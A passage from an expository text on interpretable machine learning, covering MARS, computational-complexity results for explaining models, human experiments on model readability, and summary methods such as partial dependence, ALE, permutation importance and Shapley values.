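where each hₘ is either a hinge function, max(0, xⱼ − t) or max(0, t − xⱼ), or a product of hinge functions of different features. The computer starts with a constant and repeatedly adds the pair of terms that reduces the error most. Afterwards it removes the least useful terms. The modeller can limit how many features a term may contain, and a limit of one makes the model additive.

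Suppose p is a student's Portuguese grade, a is the number of absences, and MARS produces this model (again with invented numbers):

ŷ = 10 + 0.8 max(0, p − 10) − 0.1 max(0, p − 10) max(0, a − 5)

The model predicts 10 for every student with a Portuguese grade of 10 or lower. Each point above 10 adds 0.8, minus 0.1 for every absence beyond the fifth. For a student with nine absences, each point therefore adds 0.4, so a Portuguese grade of 15 gives a prediction of 10 + 5 × 0.4 = 12. When a model has more terms, a scientist can group them by the features they contain to separate main effects from interactions. Any function can be broken down this way, but MARS produces a short list of terms, and a scientist can graph every term with one or two features.

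| Model | Same response everywhere | Continuous | Additive | What a reader looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | One coefficient for each feature |
| Small decision tree | No | No | Usually not | The path to each box |
| GAM | No | Usually | Yes | One curve for each feature |
| MARS with terms of up to two features | No | Yes | Not always | Curves, and surfaces for pairs |

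A constant response and continuity make a model easier to read, but people can read one without either. They do need to be able to split the function into a manageable number of pieces that each involve only a few measured features. A GAM guarantees this by being additive, MARS by limiting its terms, and a small tree by having few boxes.

MARS also shows that ReLUs alone do not make a model opaque, because its hinge function, max(0, xⱼ − t), is a ReLU. MARS applies each hinge to a single measured feature and multiplies at most a few hinges together. A neural network applies each ReLU to a weighted sum of all the features, then applies more ReLUs to weighted sums of the outputs, which mixes the features again.

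In Räz's view, these comparisons involve four separate influences on readability rather than a single scale: the number of features, the size of the model, the shape of the curves for single features, and the interactions between features. A modeller can trade one for another. GAMs allow complicated curves but no interactions, MARS allows interactions between simple pieces, and a small tree can have high-order interactions and still be readable. Deep networks are usually hard to read on all four counts.

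### Four cases

The number of features and the interactions between them matter most for the two formats that Termine and colleagues discuss, the graph and the weighted sum.

| | No interactions | Many interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Few features | A graph shows the whole function, and each feature has its own coefficient or curve | A graph shows the whole function |
| Many features | No graph shows the whole function, but each feature has its own coefficient or curve | Neither format is available |

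A network with one input and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 1,004,001 parameters. If the input is age, a scientist can calculate the predicted risk for every age from 0 to 100 and plot the curve. More points may be needed if the risk might rise and fall between whole-number ages. Nobody could work out the curve by looking at the weights, so the network is inference-opaque in Søgaard's sense, but this hardly matters to a scientist who wants to know how predicted risk varies with age. With two inputs, the graph is a surface, which can show any interaction between them.

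A linear regression with a million features has about a million parameters. No graph can show the whole model, and nobody could keep it all in mind, but each feature has a readable coefficient. A generalized additive model (GAM) with as many features has a readable curve for each one.

Only a model with many features and many interactions can't be shown in either format. A few interactions are much easier to show, since an otherwise additive model with 500 features and three interacting pairs needs only three surfaces in addition to its curves. But if hundreds of features interact in large groups, a graph of two features depends on the values at which the others are fixed, and no feature has a coefficient or curve of its own.

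Which case a network belongs to depends on both its architecture and the function it has learned. Søgaard observes that deep networks often learn nearly linear functions, so even a network with many features may be close to additive.

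## How much harder are such models to analyse, for computers and for people?

Arguments about what makes a model opaque rely mostly on small examples and guesses about what a reader could follow. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure the difficulty. Computer scientists prove how quickly the work of answering a question about a model grows with the model's size. Experimenters show people a model, ask them to predict its output, and count their mistakes.

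### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that every feature and the output are either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Their linear models are therefore *linear threshold models* rather than regressions. These models add up the weighted features and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold.

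Suppose a school uses such a model, with invented weights, to predict who will pass mathematics. It predicts a pass if

4 × (passed Portuguese) + 3 × (attends regularly) + 2 × (does homework) + 1 × (has a tutor) ≥ 5

Ana passed Portuguese, attends regularly and does her homework, but has no tutor. Her total is 9, so the model predicts a pass. Barceló and colleagues' questions would then be:

- How few of Ana's features would have to change to flip the prediction? This *minimum change* is two. Without the pass in Portuguese her total would be 5, which is still enough, but without regular attendance as well it would be 2.
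- How few of her features guarantee the prediction, whatever the others are? The *smallest sufficient set* also has two members. Portuguese and attendance contribute 7 between them, and no single feature contributes 5.
- If the school knows only some of a student's features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a predicted pass? For a student who passed Portuguese, there are 2³ = 8 ways, and seven of them lead to a pass. This is the *completion count*.

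A person can answer these questions by hand for four features. With 32 features, there are about 64.5 million ways to choose ten of them, so trying every set is impractical. A linear threshold model doesn't require this search. The computer ranks Ana's features by how much each supports the prediction, then changes or fixes them in order from the top. This works because each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the others.

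Ranking single changes fails for networks because the ranking can't show what a combination of changes will do. In the two-unit network for the two drugs, adding either drug alone flips the prediction for a patient who takes neither, but adding both doesn't.

### How the work grows

Computer scientists sort questions into *complexity classes* by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the problem, which here is mainly the size of the model. A question usually counts as manageable if it can be answered in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square.

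A question is in *NP* if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes far longer. "Could changing five features flip this decision?" is in NP because running the model once is enough to test any proposed set of changes. A question is in *coNP* if a computer can quickly check a counterexample that proves the answer is no, as with "Do these five features guarantee the decision?" A question is *complete* for a class if it is in that class and at least as hard as every other question in it. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete questions.

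Two other classes, *Σ₂ᵖ* and *#P*, are probably harder still. For a problem in *Σ₂ᵖ*, even checking a proposed solution can require solving a coNP problem. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a network is one such problem, since the computer has to search through many sets and rule out every counterexample to the one it picks. *#P* contains problems that involve counting solutions.

| Question | Linear threshold model | ReLU network | Decision tree |
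|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Smallest sufficient set | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Completion count | #P-complete | #P-complete | Polynomial time |

Under the usual assumptions, networks are harder to explain than linear threshold models on every question except the last, counting. Counting is hard for both because, even for a linear model, it includes the classic problem of finding how many selections of items fit into a knapsack of limited capacity.

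Barceló and colleagues find differences between the two models within this shared class. If a linear model's weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a computer can tally how many completions reach each total. With 32 features and weights from 1 to 100, no total exceeds 3,200, so the computer needs about 100,000 tally entries instead of checking up to 4.3 billion completions. Small whole-number weights do not make counting easier in this way for networks.

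A computer can also approximate the number of completions a linear model accepts to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time, which is impossible for networks under standard assumptions. But running any model on 10,000 random completions estimates the *proportion* it accepts to within about one percentage point. Approximating the count is difficult only when accepted completions are very rare, say one in a billion, because a random sample would probably contain none.

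The results don't show decision trees to be clearly easier or harder to analyse than linear models. Counting is easy for a tree, but finding the smallest sufficient set is not.

These complexity classes also do not separate deep networks from shallow ones, because the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification and limit the precision of the weights. Under a further assumption about the finer classes, they prove that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

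### Questions about the whole model

A scientist usually cares less about Ana than about students in general. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) therefore ask which features are sufficient in every possible case, meaning that the remaining features never affect a decision. For a linear threshold model, checking whether a set of features is sufficient in every case is coNP-complete, though checking whether it is sufficient for one decision takes only polynomial time.

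The school's model shows where the difficulty comes from. Having a tutor changes the prediction for a student whose only other advantage is a pass in Portuguese, because it raises the total from 4 to 5. If the weights were 6, 4, 2 and 1 and the threshold were 6, a tutor would matter only to a student whose other features added up to exactly 5. But 6, 4 and 2 can only produce even totals, so the tutor would never change a prediction, despite its positive weight. To discover this, a reader has to work out whether some of the other weights add up to a particular number. This is the *subset-sum problem*, which is easy with three weights but can be hard with hundreds of large ones, and Bassan and colleagues use it in their proof.

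A scientist could therefore know every coefficient of a linear model with a threshold and still be unable to tell whether a feature ever affects a decision. The difficulty comes from the threshold, which is a nonlinear step. Linear regression outputs the total itself, so changing a feature with a nonzero weight always changes the prediction.

For networks, checking sufficiency across all cases is also coNP-complete, so hidden layers make no difference by this measure. But finding the smallest sufficient set for a network is easier across all cases than for one decision (coNP-complete instead of Σ₂ᵖ-complete), and for decision trees the task across all cases takes only polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to a model as a whole having only one minimal sufficient set, while one decision can have exponentially many.

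### Additive models are not always easy

Additive models give each feature its own curve. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that whether they are as easy to explain as linear models depends on the curves and on the values the features can take. To find a minimum change, a computer needs the highest and lowest points of each curve, which show how far each feature could raise or lower the total. If a feature has only a few possible values, the computer can try them all. If the curve is a *spline*, made of short polynomial pieces, the computer can calculate these points. But if a small neural network produces each curve and the features are continuous, finding the minimum change is NP-complete.

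Anyone can plot a network with one input, but the plot only samples the curve at chosen points. A network that folds its input repeatedly can have over 500,000 peaks with only 40 hidden units, so a plot with a thousand points could miss the highest. Recording an input such as age in whole years removes the problem, and Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing features into a limited number of values for this reason. Rounding the model's coefficients can also make some of the counting questions manageable.

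Their results also indicate how much harder interactions make the analysis. When features have few possible values, finding a minimum change takes polynomial time for a sum of one-feature networks but is NP-complete for an ordinary network. With continuous features, it is NP-complete for both, and finding the smallest sufficient set is the only problem they studied that remains easier for the sum. Thresholds can also make *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the features, harder to compute. Computing them takes polynomial time for a spline model that predicts a number but is #P-complete for one that predicts a yes or no.

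### What worst-case results leave out

A hardness proof shows that some models of a given kind are hard to analyse, not that most are. To prove that counting is hard for networks, Barceló and colleagues build networks that imitate arbitrary logical formulas, and training may rarely produce similar networks. Trained networks also have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case, and suggest looking for properties that determine how hard a model is to analyse in practice. These theorems also don't show that typical trained networks are easy to analyse.

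Complexity classes describe how computation grows with the size of a problem, so they matter little for small problems. At a billion predictions per second, a computer could list a model's decisions for all 4.3 billion combinations of 32 yes-or-no features in about four seconds.

Useful explanations may also be harder to compute than these results imply. A sufficient set has to guarantee the decision for every way of filling in the other features, including combinations that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. A computer can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer and stops doing so if any pixel is removed. But that guarantee also covers images of cats. Excluding them requires a second model that recognises unrealistic images, and that model may have to be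 a deep network. Finding such a set then becomes NP-hard, even though the tree hasn't changed.

### Guessing the price of an apartment

How well people can read a model is a separate question, and the most careful experiments on it used only linear regression. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model.

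The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built the models to make the same predictions for these apartments. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

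After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the averages for ten ordinary apartments and, in the last column, for an invented one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million for this apartment, which was far too high.

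| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Own estimate for the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

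Seeing the coefficients made the two-feature model much easier to predict. With eight features, participants who saw the coefficients guessed worse than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in an unplanned analysis, but it recurred in their second experiment. An eight-feature linear regression is very simple by the standards of machine learning. For people without training, the advantage of a visible weighted sum can evidently disappear long before a model has hundreds of features.

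Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. Participants with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. Participants with any of the models had an average error of between $232,000 and $248,000 on ordinary apartments, compared with $331,000 for those without one.

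Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the odd apartment's inflated price than those who did not. This surprised the researchers, who had expected visible coefficients to help people notice the mistake. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to US levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants first estimated every price without any model, and the difference disappeared.

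Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's strange layout, and that people who had correctly guessed the model's high prediction then stuck to it. Their fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but participants who could see the coefficients were still worse at correcting the model's error, so sticking to an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. A message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. The harm therefore seems to come from distraction and to be easy to prevent.

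### Trees, logistic regression and a tiny network

Those experiments varied the number of features and the visibility of the model but not its nonlinearity. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared three types of fully visible model: decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into probabilities) and ReLU networks with three units per hidden layer. The models had between two and five features and were trained on artificial data. Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for a given input, using a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. This tests what Lipton calls simulatability. They then had to give the output for a slightly different input; they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

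| Correct answers among 930 participants | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would have given about 50% on either of the single tasks. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the network could have been due to chance, so people could follow a worksheet for a network about as well as for a weighted sum. When the input changed, participants did worse with the network than with logistic regression, and no better than chance. This is to be expected, since the same change in an input doesn't always change a network's output by the same amount, as it does with a weighted sum.

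The experiment can't fully separate the effects of nonlinearity and size, because the networks also needed more operations than the other models. Slack and colleagues report that some participants spent over half an hour on a network, and that people struggled with models of more than about 100 operations. The experiment included no trees or logistic regressions that large. Still, if people fail at a network with a handful of hidden units, they would also fail at one with thousands.

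The best format for explaining a model may depend on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks on six features and gave 340 participants a simpler approximation of the network, shown as linear weights, a decision tree or both. Over 27,600 trials, participants predicted the network's decisions or changed one feature to flip them. Weights helped most with predictions of wine quality, where the features act more linearly, and trees helped most with predictions of whether mushrooms are edible, where the features act less linearly. Part of this difference may reflect how well each approximation matched the network, because an inaccurate approximation would mislead participants even if it were easy to read. Participants also found trees harder to use from memory than with the diagram in front of them.

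### A language model as the reader

As AI agents take over more data analysis, they will read some of the models themselves. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o a printed description of a fitted model and tested it with questions, such as what the model predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given output. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tests for ordinary linear regression, 66% for a small tree, and 17% for TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tables of data. It passed between 71% and 80% for new types of model that coding agents had designed to be readable by language models.

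The order matches the usual view of which models are readable, but the exact scores are weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and far more capable models have since replaced it. TabPFN's low score also depends on what its printed description contained, since no reader can work out predictions from a description that omits the necessary information.

### Comparing the proofs with the experiments

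Both the proofs and the experiments show that it is harder to work out how a network's decision would respond to a change in the input than how a linear model's would. Running a network once is easy for a computer, and Slack and colleagues' participants did it nearly as well as they ran a logistic regression. The difficulty starts when a question involves inputs that the reader hasn't worked through.

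Complexity classes are a poor guide to which small models people will find easy. People did best with decision trees, although the smallest sufficient set of features is harder to compute for a tree than for a linear threshold model. Going from two features to eight makes almost no difference to a computer, but it nearly doubled people's errors in predicting the output of a regression they could see. Rawshan and colleagues' participants were also worse at working out how to change a model's decision than at predicting it, even though a computer can almost immediately find the smallest change that flips a linear threshold model's decision.

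Neither kind of research tests trained scientists who use a model to learn about a phenomenon. Most of the participants were members of the public, and nearly all the tasks were about the model's output. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) included some machine learning experts among its 25 participants. The participants answered 83.2% of five warm-up questions correctly, but those questions were also about the model. Someone could answer all such questions correctly and still mistake a suppressor variable for a cause of disease.

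Singh and colleagues gave four AI agents 13 datasets, each with a question about the data and a reference analysis by human experts. Access to the newly designed models raised the agents' scores by 8% to 73%. Some of those models were both easier to read and better at predicting, so the improvement can't be credited to readability alone.

Of all the tasks in the experiments with people, judging the odd apartment was the closest to making a scientific judgement, because participants had to compare the model with what they knew about homes. Seeing the coefficients made them worse at this comparison. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the apartment by looking at the coefficients and noticing that the model valued extra bathrooms too highly. Researchers who know what to look for, and have time to look, may benefit from a readable model even though these participants did not.

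## Which plots and scores replace the missing graph and coefficients, and what do they hide?

A scientist who can't read a network's weights can still run the network on any input and record the output. Most methods for summarising a fitted function do this many times and condense the results. Some draw a curve for each feature to replace the missing graph, while others give each feature a number to replace the missing coefficient. Almost all of them take averages, which can hide large differences among the values averaged.

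Two small models from earlier sections illustrate what these plots and scores hide. The drug network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The four points are equally common here. The suppressor model is ŷ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = s + n is signal plus noise and x₂ = n is the noise alone.

### Partial dependence and the curves behind it

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced *partial dependence* plots in 2001. To find the height of the curve at a value v of one feature, the computer overwrites that feature with v in every recorded case, leaves the other features alone, runs the model on the altered cases and averages the predictions:

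PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, the other features of case i)

Repeating this for other values of v gives the partial dependence curve. In a linear model, changing one feature doesn't affect what the others contribute, so the curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. In an additive model, it is the feature's own curve plus a constant.

The curve hides the first drug's effect in the drug network. With x₁ set to 0, the outputs are 0 for patients who don't take the second drug and 1 for those who do, so the average is 0.5. With x₁ set to 1, the outputs are 1 and 0, and the average is again 0.5. The curve is therefore flat, as if the first drug made no difference to anyone.

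In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2014), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed plotting each case's predictions separately, before averaging them, as *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves. In the drug network, the curve for a patient without the second drug rises from 0 to 1, and the curve for a patient with it falls from 1 to 0. For a linear model, the curves are parallel lines whose slope is the coefficient. For any additive model, they have the same shape at different heights, so curves that aren't parallel reveal an interaction.

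Goldstein and colleagues found the same thing in real data when they fitted a random forest to house prices in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence on the average age of the homes was almost flat, perhaps declining slightly. But the curves for individual tracts fanned out, differing by up to about 14% of the whole range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts with larger homes and fall in the others.

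The colouring was necessary because an ICE plot shows that a feature interacts with others, but not which ones. Thousands of curves also hide one another. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) handles both problems by grouping similar curves and finding a simple rule that describes the cases in each group.

### Averaging over cases that exist

Partial dependence averages over all cases, whatever their original value of the feature. The *conditional* version uses only cases that really have the value v (in practice, a value close to it) and averages their unaltered predictions:

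Cⱼ(v) = E[f(X) | Xⱼ = v]

The two curves can differ completely. In the suppressor model, x₁ averages 0, so the partial dependence at x₂ = v is 0 − v, a line with slope −1. The conditional curve averages predictions only over cases with x₂ = v, where x₁ = s + v. Those predictions are (s + v) − v = s, which averages 0 for every v, so the curve is flat.

Both curves are correct. Partial dependence shows how the prediction changes when only x₂ changes, while the conditional curve shows the model's average prediction for cases with a given x₂. The flat curve does not mean that the model does not use x₂.

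For a linear model whose features are linearly related, the conditional curve for one feature is a line whose slope is the coefficient from a regression on that feature alone. In the earlier flu example, the partial dependence on vaccination has a slope of −0.05, while the conditional curve has a slope of +0.028.

The conditional curve for one feature picks up the effects of others. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, considers this a defect. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it a strength because, if the model is the best possible predictor under squared error, the curve equals the average outcome at each value of the feature, which scientists often want to know.

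Apley proposes a third curve, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), which isolates one feature without moving any case far from where it was. The computer takes these steps:

1. It divides the feature's range into intervals that each hold about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, it runs the model with the feature at the top of the interval and again with the feature at the bottom, and subtracts.
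3. It averages these differences within each interval.
4. It adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing v, then shifts the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Before the shift, the height of the curve is

Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, others of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, others of case i)]

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, the inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of that interval. Subtracting cancels whatever the other features contribute on their own. ALE therefore recovers the coefficient of a linear model as a slope, and each feature's own curve in an additive model. For x₂ in the suppressor model, the slope is −1, as with partial dependence. ALE is also cheaper. It needs two runs of the model per case however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

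It doesn't solve the problem of interactions. In the drug network, the step from 0 to 1 adds 1 for half of the patients and subtracts 1 for the rest, so the ALE curve is flat too. If the features are also correlated, the three methods can give three different answers. Take f = x₁x₂, with both features normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. After centring, the curves for x₁ are

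- partial dependence: 0
- conditional: ρ(x₁² − 1)
- ALE: ρ(x₁² − 1)/2

(Apley's printed ALE curve omits the factor of ½ that the integral in the definition produces.) None of these curves shows the true effect of x₁, because that effect depends on x₂. Apley therefore advises against interpreting single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong.

### Permutation importance and its rivals

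A single number per feature is easier to report than a curve. Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* for random forests in 2001. The computer shuffles one feature's column, so that each case gets another case's value, and measures how much the total loss L rises:

VIⱼ = Σ [L(yᵢ, prediction with xⱼ shuffled) − L(yᵢ, original prediction)]

Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permuting feature j in a linear model fitted by least squares raises the squared error per case by an average of 2βⱼ² times the feature's variance. This importance score therefore reflects the size of the coefficient and the feature's variance, but not the coefficient's sign.

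In the drug network, shuffling x₁ changes its value for half of the patients on average, and each change flips the output, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. Permutation importance therefore detects a feature that all three averaged curves miss, but it can't show whether the drug helps or harms, or that its effect depends on the other drug.

"Importance" has other definitions, which give different results when features are correlated. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes *marginal* importance (how much a feature reduces the error of a model that has no features), *conditional* importance (how much it reduces the error of a model that already has all the others) and *Shapley* importance (its average contribution over every set of features that could precede it). The table shows all three for the suppressor example, using the best linear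 model for each set of features.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Marginal importance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley importance | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For x₂, the marginal score (0) measures association with the target and the conditional score (0.5) measures usefulness alongside x₁, the two senses of importance described earlier. The permutation scores are harder to use because shuffling either feature raises the model's error above 1, the error from always guessing the average. The model's predictions depend on x₁ and x₂ containing the same noise, and shuffling one of them breaks that match.

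Conditional importance can mislead in the opposite direction, because features that duplicate each other all look dispensable. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Dropping either one and refitting raises the error by about 0.02, but dropping both raises it by 3.98. Hooker and Mentch know of no more reliable check than removing each pair of features and refitting, which requires 496 extra models for 32 features.

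Shuffling can also preserve the correlations if each replacement value is drawn from those that are plausible given the case's other features. In one simulation in *LUCID* (2026), ordinary permutation importance is 2 regardless of the correlation ρ between two features, while this restricted version is 2(1 − ρ²), or 0.38 at ρ = 0.9. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, gives an example in which two features have a correlation of 0.8 but only one affects the target. The restricted score correctly indicates that the other feature adds nothing.

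### Shapley values for a single prediction

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's average output when it has the case's true values for the features in a set S and values drawn from the data for the rest. The computer adds the features one at a time, records how much v changes when feature j arrives, and averages over all M! orders of the M features:

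φⱼ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features that came before j in each order.

The drug network predicts 1 for the patient at (1, 0), who takes only the first drug. The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known or when only one of them is, and 1 when both are known. The first feature revealed therefore adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, whichever order they come in. Averaged over the two orders, each feature's Shapley value is 0.25.

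The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between the prediction and the average, as Shapley values always do. But they don't show that the features only work in combination, because an additive model could give this patient the same values. They also don't show the effect of changing either feature alone, which would lower the prediction by 1, not by 0.25 or 0.5. For a patient who takes both drugs, each feature gets −0.25. The first drug's Shapley value averages zero over everyone who takes it, so the average hides the interaction too.

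*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) notes that for a linear model, the Shapley value formula reduces to βⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ). This is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance above or below its mean. A feature with a large coefficient gets a value of zero in any case where it is average, so a small Shapley value in one case doesn't show that the model hardly uses the feature.

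### Inputs that never occur

Partial dependence, ICE curves, permutation importance and the version of Shapley values just described all combine one case's value of a feature with another case's values of the rest. If the features are correlated, many of these combinations are impossible. Hooker and Mentch note that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In Britton's example from health records, a partial dependence plot assigns children the height of a tall adult.

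This doesn't distort the summary of a linear model, because its slopes are the same everywhere. In the suppressor example, a case with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 3 would need a signal of −5, five standard deviations below its average, but the slope there is still −1. A flexible model can predict almost anything in regions like this, where there is almost no data.

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance in simulations where they knew the true coefficients. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a coefficient of 1, and the first two had a correlation parameter of 0.9. With 2,000 cases, permutation importance for a linear regression ranked the features correctly. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient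 of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model agreed. The misranking appeared only when a flexible model was fitted to correlated features, as happens in many scientific studies.

A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is closely correlated with x₁, so the cases lie along a diagonal and the corners where one variable is high and the other is low are empty. In those corners, each tree predicts the average outcome in whichever of its boxes extends that far, and the cases in that box may come from either end of the diagonal. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into the empty corners, where the predictions change, so x₂ looks important although it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on similar data, the predictions varied much more in the empty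 corners than near the diagonal.

Correlated features also distort curves. Apley generated 200 cases with x₁ and x₂ lying along a diagonal, set y = x₁ + x₂², and fitted a large decision tree. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values because it averaged in predictions from a corner with no data. The conditional curves for the two features were almost identical because each mixed both effects. The ALE curves were close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. Across 50 neural networks fitted to noisy versions of the same data, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

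The alternatives take more work, because refitting requires a new model for each feature and restricted shuffling requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important for predicting hourly bicycle rentals by the standard permutation score, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and refitted the forest. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) still warn against unrestricted shuffling and propose restricted shuffles and scores based on ALE designs instead. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also bases an importance score on ALE.

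### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a summary should use only realistic cases. The debate is mostly about Shapley values, which require filling in the features outside the set S. The *marginal* (or interventional) version draws those features from the whole dataset, while the *conditional* (or observational) version draws them only from cases that match the features in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential in the whole method.

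Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. In their example, two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x₁. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The marginal version attributes all 0.5 to x₁. The conditional version attributes 0.25 to each feature, even though x₂ doesn't appear in the model, because knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁. Janzing and colleagues reason that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, they argue, we should set its value and leave the others as they were, which deliberately breaks the correlations.

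The effect also occurs when features are correlated but not identical. In a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), a feature that the model ignores has a conditional score of 1.28 and a marginal score of 0. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data without using body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under the conditional version because it correlates with waist circumference and other features.

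Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. One of their arguments applies to the same two duplicated features. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same prediction for every case that can occur, yet the marginal version gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. The conditional version explains both models identically.

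Researchers trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people, and its conditional Shapley value for sex hardly changed, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. An auditor who looked only at the marginal value would conclude that the problem had gone away, although the network was treating almost everyone as before.

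Frye and colleagues also tested explanations where the right answer was known. They generated cases with 20 features that normally agree, along with a few outliers whose first five features contradict the rest. A model identified every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the largest Shapley values. The marginal version did not do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional version made far fewer errors, but it used the exact distribution of the features. With real data, a researcher has to estimate how every set of features depends on every other. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, offer ways to estimate this and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

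Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. For example, an applicant refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. Using loan records, Chen's team changed each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the model's output falls when the feature is set to its average.

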